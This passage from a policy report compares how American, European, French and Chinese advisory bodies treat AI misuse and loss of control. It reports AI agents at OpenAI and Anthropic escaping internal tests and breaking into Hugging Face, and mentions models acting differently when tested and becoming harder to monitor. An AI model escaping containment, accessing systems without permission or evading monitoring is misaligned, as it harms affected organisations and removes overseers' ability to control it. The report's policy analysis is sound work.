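But the rule deals with incidents that somebody has discovered and can still fix, whereas people might not notice a true loss of control or be able to reverse it. A developer cannot report an escape it has not noticed, and no court could make a company pay for a disaster that killed millions. Liability can still discourage recklessness beforehand, but only if the company knows how to make its system safe, and the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute know of no method that guarantees this.

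Kupor came closer to addressing the problem in an interview on 12 October. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he acknowledged concerns about controlling more capable systems and expected safeguards to develop along with the technology. He also wanted independent auditors to report to company boards, with the government keeping the ability to check their findings. Under the September accord, auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Such an audit could uncover an early failure of control, provided the auditors' tests are good enough to detect it and the model does not behave differently when tested.

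"Model control and accountability" therefore clearly covers small failures of control, but covers catastrophic ones only if PCAST chooses to include them. The Force's rating for loss of control is "named only". It would rise to "studied" if the commissioned report examined whether people could lose the ability to stop an advanced system, even if the council concluded that they would not. These accounts of the charter and the meeting also do not mention recursive self-improvement, although the British directors' warning to their prime minister centred on it.

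### The risk of coming second

The administration's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is that rivals would carry on. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind increases known and unknown dangers, especially from adversaries. He argued that being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with them. Kupor likewise said that no "magical kill switch" would stop other countries if America slowed down.

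Clayton also denies that speed and safety are opposed. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him as saying that the government promoted aviation and air safety together. He believes that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can address harms from AI. Bessent went further and called industry leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

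The argument about rivals is strong when applied to misuse. If a hostile government had much better hacking tools than the United States, American power stations and hospitals would be in more danger, and a pause by American companies alone would not prevent this. Defenders also benefit from having the best models first, because they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

This argument is much weaker for loss of control. A system that nobody can stop would endanger Americans whichever country built it, and a race gives each side less time to find out whether its systems are safe. The lead helps only if the leader uses some of that time for caution. Trump told industry executives that the American lead was "very big". If he is right, the country can delay somewhat and still stay ahead. If the lead is only a few months, as the Commerce Department's comparison of Chinese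 and American models suggested, the United States has less time both for caution and to prepare for what a rival builds.

The aviation comparison also has a weakness. Air safety depended on binding rules, compulsory crash investigations, and regulators who could ground aircraft. The Force has no such powers, and Clayton's proposal for mandatory incident reports would provide only some of them.

Critics also point out that the most striking incident of the year began in the United States. In a letter to Trump dated 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) described OpenAI's escaped model as the clearest warning anyone could have asked for. No foreign rival was involved, and America's lead in AI did not prevent the escape. The incident caused no catastrophe, so it is not enough to determine how large the danger is, but it shows that a leading American AI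 company can lose track of its own agents.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a position between the administration and those who want a slowdown. They accept that the United States should extend its lead over China, but see the lead as a way to gain time for managing risk. They want the government to learn more about how far AI companies have automated their own research, and to define thresholds at which that automation would become dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

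Fist and colleagues are unsure whether such "pacing" would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. They argue for preparing now because the government will not be able to choose pacing later unless it can already see what is happening inside the companies. The Force could recommend that kind of preparation without giving up its goal of staying first, but it would have to extend its planned reporting system beyond breaches and hacks to the companies' use of AI to build more AI.

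## The European Union's scientific panel and France's AI commission

European Union law lets the EU's AI Office require companies to answer its questions, a power that Trump's Super Intelligence Force lacks. The Office can seek fines for developers that ignore it. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises the Office and can formally warn it about a particular model. The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, and by late November the Office had used some of their questions in requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests. France is subject to the same law, but its own 2024 AI commission focused mainly on investment and growth.

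### The AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 within its digital department. The Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its AI Safety unit identifies the dangers of the most capable models, looks for ways to reduce those dangers, and works on testing methods.

The same organisation therefore both assesses risks and enforces the rules against them. Europe stopped combining these roles in food safety after the scandals of the 1990s. The outside panel restores some of the separation, because its members may not take instructions from anyone, including the Commission.

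The Office also briefs other bodies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office told the Advisory Forum, whose members come from companies, civil society and academia, about new AI capabilities, safety incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later, the AI Board, which represents the member states, heard a review of technological developments.

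### How the law defines the danger

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because the model could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through products that other companies build on the model. A systemic risk can therefore fall well short of a catastrophe, but the Act's introductory text gives examples that could amount to one, including help with weapons, offensive hacking, failures of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

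The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as the size of its training data or the number of its users. The second route matters because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to make models more capable with less computing.

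Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how they can meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to look for systemic risks in general and to examine four specific ones in every case.

| Risk in the code | What it covers | Place in this comparison |
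|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping people carry out attacks or cause accidents | Misuse |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Misuse |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Outside the ratings, which count only weapons and attacks on essential services |
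| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Loss of control |

The code thus gives loss of control the same standing as biological weapons, which is unusual. The American centre's mandate lists only "demonstrable" risks as examples, and the British ministry left loss of control out of its examples when it renamed its institute. A company that signs the European code can't set loss of control aside as speculation, even if it thinks the danger is remote.

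Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance another way.

The code's eighth commitment also requires developers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that the arrangements are sound. Staff with these responsibilities must have enough money, information and computing power to carry them out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment using the practice of other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. If an agent escapes from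 a company that has followed the checklist, investigators should at least be able to identify who was responsible for preventing the escape.

### Choosing the panel

In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60, the most the rules allow. Hundreds of people applied between June and September 2025. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers took effect. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and the panel pays those who do specific tasks, such as drafting an opinion.

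The panel's membership is limited by nationality. Every EU country should have at least one member and none may have more than three, and at least 80 per cent of the panel must come from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that member states had insisted on these quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use an exception in the rules to choose specialists who had tested such models independently, since earlier European expert groups had been full of generalists.

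The membership list on the European Commission's page for the panel partly addresses his point. All 27 member states have a seat, including Malta and Cyprus, but ten members come from countries outside the 80 per cent quota. They include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and experts from Britain, the United States and China. The rules would have allowed twelve such members, so the quota did not force the Commission to turn away more outsiders, though guaranteeing every member state a seat may have kept out stronger candidates from larger countries.

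The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are strict about current ties. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a model provider during the term. Many members of Trump's science council could not meet this requirement. Panel members must also publish a declaration of interests and keep companies' information confidential. The rules do not exclude former employees of developers, such as Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. That is probably sensible, because few people outside the companies know how they build and test their models.

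A panel that is independent of the industry can still have a narrow range of opinion. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members work at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more used to belong to it. A critic could say that the panel leans towards researchers who already take extreme risks seriously. The panel also includes other outlooks. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told the Italian news site Key4biz (*I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*) that the central problem was to measure how reliable AI systems are before people delegate tasks to them.

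Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has been named Lead Scientific Adviser in the AI Office. The Commission's page still listed him as a panel member in November. Holding both roles could help him tell the panel what the Office needs, but it also means that one of the panel's independent experts has a role in the organisation the panel is supposed to advise independently.

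### One alert, step by step

The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. Suppose a member reads a technical paper suggesting that a newly released model can break into hospital networks across Europe with little human help. An alert would then proceed as follows.

1. The member persuades colleagues that there is reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel can also act if it suspects that a model meets the legal test for systemic risk and the Commission has not yet classified it that way.
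2. If the panel needs documents from the developer, one third of the members can authorise a request to the Commission. With 60 members, that means 20. A member acting as rapporteur must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may refuse it.
3. The panel votes on the alert. A simple majority is enough.
4. The alert goes to the AI Office. It must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the panel's reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu. The panel can add information that it gathered itself.
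5. The Office informs the AI Board, so the member states learn of the warning. It can then demand information from the developer and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model. Members of the panel may carry out that evaluation.
6. The Commission decides what to do. It can classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, or require the developer to correct the fault. In a serious case, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

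The Commission does not have to take the last two steps. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, it "may exercise" its powers after an alert. It could lawfully do nothing even if a majority of the panel warned that a model was helping people make weapons. The Office also does not need an alert before it questions a company, as it sent its first requests in August 2026 without any reported alert.

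The Commission would still find an alert hard to ignore, because the member states would know about it and the Commission would have to explain its inaction if the danger proved real. In Britain and the United States, by contrast, a minister or official can set aside a private warning. The alert's legal effect is mainly procedural. It puts a scientific judgement on record before 27 governments and gives the Commission a clear ground for an evaluation.

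The panel does not appear to have sent an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions none in its description of the panel's work up to 23 November 2026, and no public report of one had appeared by then. An alert containing confidential material might not become public immediately, but the simpler explanation is that the Office was already asking about the year's most worrying incidents, so the panel had little to gain from a formal warning about them.

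### The panel's first work

The panel has focused first on loss of control. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what the newest models are doing.

The panel then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, state whether each had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. At the November meeting, members began planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

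The panel receives a rating of "studied" for loss of control because it has devoted a meeting to the subject, treated self-improvement as part of it, and helped to question the companies. It also receives "studied" for misuse, though more narrowly, because its work on weapons and cyberattacks had only reached the planning stage. An alert or a published recommendation would raise either rating to "urged".

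### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026. The first reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face came days before that date. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had been silent about the break-in.

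According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office used its new powers on 29 August to send one set of binding requests about model security, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. So most of the companies approached in the first month were asked about copyright and openness, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

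A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, 3 per cent would be €600 million.

In October the Commission then asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about the escaped agents. A request for information comes before formal proceedings and does not imply that the company broke the law, so Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* overstates this step by calling it the start of an investigation. In November the Commission asked both companies for further details, including about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

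The incidents have exposed uncertainty about when the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation. A Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, whether the rules apply could depend on whether an escaped agent affected a European company, which may be why the Office asked. Punto Informatico adds that such a broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

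If the official's reading is right, the unreleased models that the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute had warned about would come under EU law only after they had escaped. The law could punish carelessness and might deter it, but the Office would have little opportunity to inspect the models beforehand.

By late November, the Commission had publicly reported asking questions about the incidents, but had not reported any fines or restrictions. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French AI risk management non-profit, had argued in July that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. The Office has some reason to be patient, since it must establish the facts before it can defend a penalty in court. The EU also faces political pressure not to impose penalties. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American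 companies and threatened consequences.

A more basic problem is that the Office must rely largely on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

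The AI Office can demand an answer from a company and punish a false one, but the company risks punishment only if someone in Brussels can tell that the answer is false. Britain's institute has nearly the opposite problem, since it can find a model's faults but cannot require a company to give it access to the model.

The Office is a regulator as well as a source of expertise, so the scale for advisers doesn't fit it perfectly. Its rating is "studied" for both misuse and loss of control. Its safety unit works on the systemic risks in the code, and the Office has questioned companies about hacking by agents that had escaped their control. Virkkunen went further in August, when she told a Finnish broadcaster that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security risks, according to *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026). Her warning does not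 count towards the Office's rating because she is a politician.

### The chief scientific advisers

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors advises the Commission on all subjects, much as the chief adviser does in Britain. For most of the period since 2023, it treated AI as a tool. Its 2024 opinion was about how scientists could make better use of AI. According to SCNAT's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*, the opinion proposed a new European institute that would offer scientists computing power, training, and research into the ethical and legal problems of relying on AI in science. In December 2025 the group published a six-page statement on AI in crisis management (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management*).

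Its tone was much more urgent by 16 November 2026, when it issued a statement with the Commission's ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, says that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) notes that the Commission called the joint format unusual.

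The advisers asked the Commission not to weaken existing law under outside pressure. They accepted that low-risk uses of AI could move quickly, but wanted stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also said Europe must be able to evaluate AI systems without depending on the companies that make them, and should learn from near misses as well as accidents. Their advice on evaluation agrees with the open letter's, although they are appointed by the Commission and are not campaigning.

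Reversibility gives officials a useful way to sort AI systems without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. An operator can switch off a faulty chatbot and replace it the same day. If a country's electricity grid came to depend on an AI agent that no engineer fully understood, switching the agent off to prevent a blackout might cause one. The advisers' test would justify more caution about the grid agent, even to someone who doubts that AI will ever resist its operators.

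The group narrowly qualifies as "urged" on loss of control, because it pressed the Commission for stronger oversight of highly autonomous systems whose effects are hard to undo. On misuse, it qualifies for no higher than "named only", because the statement's summary calls for security in general terms and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

### France's AI commission

France is part of the same legal system but took advice differently. In September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a commission on AI. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a technology executive who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Its members included Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as well as academics and a trade unionist.

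The commission delivered *IA : notre ambition pour la France* in March 2024. It warned against excessive pessimism or optimism about AI, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. Its 25 recommendations would have cost about €5 billion a year for five years. They included a large investment fund, more computing power, training for the whole population, easier access to data, and a world organisation for AI. The commission gave catastrophic and existential risk little weight in this programme and treated falling behind as the main danger for France.

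The French commission's membership probably helps explain its conclusions. LeCun had publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity's survival, and Mensch's company, Mistral, needed capital and computing power to compete with American rivals. Neither man could have joined the EU's scientific panel while he held his job. Their advice could still be right. Mensch knew better than most academics what a European developer lacked, and a government that wants an AI industry has good reason to ask him. But the commission was poorly suited to judging how dangerous the industry's products might become.

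The French commission's priorities were also easier to defend when it reported, more than two years before AI agents broke out of their developers' tests. The commission rates no higher than "named only" for either misuse or loss of control because its programme was about developing and spreading AI.

French scientists did not all have the same priorities. A joint statement published by the Académie des sciences (2024) warned of critical risks to democracy, society and human understanding as AI-generated content spreads, and called for legally enforced standards. These risks are closer to the code's category of harmful manipulation than to weapons or loss of control.

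### INESIA and French voices in 2026

The French government announced its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris. INESIA is an arrangement among existing bodies and has no legal existence of its own. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security runs it together with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

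| Member | Normal work |
|---|---|
| ANSSI | National cyber security agency |
| Inria | Public research institute for computing |
| LNE | National laboratory for measurement and testing |
| PEReN | Technical experts who help the state regulate digital platforms |

The founding programme has three parts: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting AI regulation, and evaluating models' performance and reliability. France could start quickly because it did not have to create an agency or recruit a staff from nothing. ANSSI's engineers already understood cyberattacks, for example, and LNE already tested products. But each member also has its own work and can move staff off joint projects to do it. Because the security secretariat has a leading role, some findings will probably stay secret.

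INESIA rates at least "named only" for misuse based on its founding programme alone. Tests of whether models help with weapons or attacks on essential services would raise that rating to "studied". The programme's wording is too general to support a rating for loss of control.

In 2026 some of the clearest French calls for action came from outside the government's advisory bodies. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, was among the organisations behind the open letter on enforcement. On 1 December, Digital Minister Anne Le Hénanff said that Europe should play an important part in shaping AI safety rules, at a meeting where several EU ministers called for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. France also has three experts on the EU's scientific panel, the most allowed for any country: Céline Castets-Renard, Raja Chatila and Tom David. They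 sit as individuals, not as representatives of France, and can help the panel send the Commission a formal warning about French as well as American models.

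## China's expert committees and safety association

Some of the scientists closest to China's government have said publicly that advanced AI could escape human control or even destroy humanity, but outsiders can see very little of the advice that reaches the country's leaders. The main public evidence is a safety framework from a standards committee and a few texts from an association that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. In September 2026, China agreed to hold talks with the United States on AI risks.

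### Who gives the advice

The national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, is the closest Chinese equivalent of an advisory council. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has chaired it and also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, the committee published ethical norms for AI that included a call to keep AI always under human control (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

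The Chinese Academy of Sciences provides individual advisers as well as research. Zeng Yi, a professor at its Institute of Automation, sits on the expert committee and has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and member of the academy, received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and much more powerful species and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

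Technical committees write the standards that companies follow. The most important for AI is TC260, the national committee on cyber security standards. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI.

State-linked laboratories that test models include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does similar work for the city of Beijing.

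### How advice reaches the leadership

Academics bring many policy ideas to the Communist Party's top leaders. Singer and colleagues explain that professors often advise senior leaders, and that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals. A professor who fears a catastrophe can therefore raise the concern with senior leaders, but probably has to present safety as compatible with economic growth.

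The Communist Party leadership sets broad goals. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee, called for a system to supervise AI safety. It listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyber security, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, so it is unclear whether the leaders had catastrophic risk in mind. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

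The regulators' part of the process is easier to follow. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, went through these stages, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* and an analysis by Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*:

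1. The CAC guided the project.
2. CNCERT brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft the text. The contributors included Alibaba and Huawei.
3. TC260 issued the result as a technical document with no binding force.
4. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help turn its system for grading risks into a formal standard.

The last stage can be quick. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after the first version of the framework. Some of the resulting standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

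Outsiders cannot see who briefed the Politburo, or which warnings the leaders heard and rejected. Singer and colleagues think Xi's language suggests that the scientists behind the safety association may be influencing him, but Geopolitechs argues that academic debates on AI governance seem to have had limited influence on policy. The timing is inconclusive, because the Politburo met two months after the association's launch but the party had already made AI safety a goal the previous summer.

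### The safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, the summit's official list of events described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

Before the launch, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's institute. The government avoided choosing between them by supporting a network. The members that Singer and colleagues discuss are very different.

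| Member | What it is | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Leading science and engineering university | The association's address, its phone number and several of its best-known experts |
| BAAI | Government-backed research centre | Model evaluations, although US trade restrictions may discourage foreign partners |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-linked research laboratory | Model evaluations |
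| CAICT | Research institute under the industry ministry | Model evaluations and work with industry |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | Another body under the industry ministry | Probably administrative support, or a voice for industrial development |

The association's legal standing is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced it in Paris, wrote that it was "established with government support", but did not name a department. Singer and colleagues suggest that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, might sponsor it. In mid-2025 they found that the association, unlike the British institute, appeared to have no separate budget, staff or research team.

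The association's website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

The association's main known output is a document of six proposals from its launch. The association asked countries to cooperate against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, to spend more on safety research, and to set early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also wanted governments to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The document did not specify any thresholds or tests for detecting such models.

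### Coordinator or technical institute?

The association says its job is "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes abroad. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it fundamentally different from the British and American institutes and suggests that the network might reflect a lack of unified leadership among Chinese researchers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Shanghai AI conference of July 2025 as an opportunity for the association to engage foreign counterparts, which also fits a diplomatic role.

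The case that the association has a technical role depends on its members. In 2024, before the association existed, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified several government-linked bodies doing work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes. Most of the association's current members appear in that paper. Members have continued to publish separately. In January 2026, for example, CAICT issued a report on AI safety governance for industry under its own name.

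The first view is therefore more accurate for the association itself, because China's technical capacity in this field belongs to the association's members, which had it before they joined. A coordinator can still be useful, since it gives foreign institutes a contact for comparing tests or discussing an incident. In September 2025, however, Geopolitechs predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad.

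### The Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is the fullest official Chinese text on these risks. The first version (2024) divides risks into technical flaws and dangers from how people use AI. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also mentions cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets. It proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, removing features that people might abuse, and tracing who uses a system and for what.

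The passage on loss of control is a single sentence describing a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans". TC260 placed it last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order. The first remedy in the corresponding section is to filter training data and check outputs, which would do little to stop a system already copying itself.

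The second version gives both subjects more space.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Technical flaws and risks from use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses |
| Weapons | AI makes weapons easier for non-experts to develop | Terrorists may obtain weapons knowledge from a model that can look up documents |
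| Open models | Flaws in a base model can pass to systems built on it | Criminals may also find it easier to train "malicious models" |
| Loss of control | One item under ethical risks | The first of the principles for trustworthy AI in a new appendix |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious |

The table draws on Sheehan and Singer and on SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. According to Geopolitechs, the framework's first version already included the category of wider social effects, but TC260's official text of that version has only the other two categories.

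The 2024 text already included the exclusion of weapons data from training, which Sheehan and Singer cite as one of the countermeasures in version 2.0, so the change on weapons is smaller than some commentary implies. The new element, in their view, is an unusually detailed official admission that modern training absorbs knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. That admission makes excluding weapons data look like a weaker remedy, because a developer cannot easily remove all the chemistry and biology that a weapon-maker might use and still have a model useful to scientists.

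TC260 made a more substantial change on loss of control. It now calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The Alan Turing Institute's doubts about kill switches also apply to these emergency controls. Hong Yanqing, a law and cyber security specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival (China Daily, 2025).

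Searching Chinese documents for "loss of control" would exaggerate how often officials discuss AI escaping human control, because the phrase has other meanings too. In version 2.0, TC260 uses it for weapons knowledge that spreads beyond the people who should have it, which is a form of misuse. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua's security studies centre (CISS), found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature and proposed two: a system no longer works as its rules or people's wishes require, or people can no longer steer it.

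The grading system also has a gap for unreleased models. It considers how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. A model that runs a province's electricity grid would presumably score high on all three, but a powerful model that its developer has not yet released has no users, so it might score high only on intelligence. The agents that broke out at OpenAI in July 2026 had not yet been released.

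### What laboratories test and what the law requires

Some evaluations by CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory check for output that the government considers harmful to China's image. Others resemble foreign tests for catastrophic risk, for example by checking whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues give no scores for these tests and note that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

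Chinese scientists have also built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Like the American centre's biology test, it measures how a model responds but not whether its answers would work. It also provides little evidence of whether an AI agent would escape its operators' control.

China's binding rules on AI mostly address problems other than catastrophic risk. China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2021 and required labels on deepfakes since 2022. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out safety evaluations, which focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. A 2024 standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists more than 30 risks. Many, such as biased algorithms and leaked personal data, would be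 familiar to a European regulator. Others concern how a model should answer questions about China's history and political system.

Testing a model for forbidden political answers reveals little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. But it gives the state experience in requiring tests before a product reaches the public, and regulators could add weapons or self-copying to what they test for if leaders decided to. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer doubted that content would lose its priority.

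For frontier risks, China has so far relied more on promises from companies. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. These resemble the voluntary commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

### The dialogue with the United States

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But a few days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*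 adds that Guo wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has given the most detail on the agenda, said the United States and China could discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he added that the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* quotes his warning that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

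Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the incident channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that accesses websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

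Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, a quick and credible explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But each side would have to reveal its failures to its main rival, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

These accounts do not identify China's technical advisers for the dialogue. Triolo suggested that staff for the channel could work through existing safety institutions. The safety association was set up to deal with foreign counterparts, so it is a natural candidate for exchanges about testing. CNCERT may be better suited to the incident channel, since it already handles computer emergencies and helped draft the framework.

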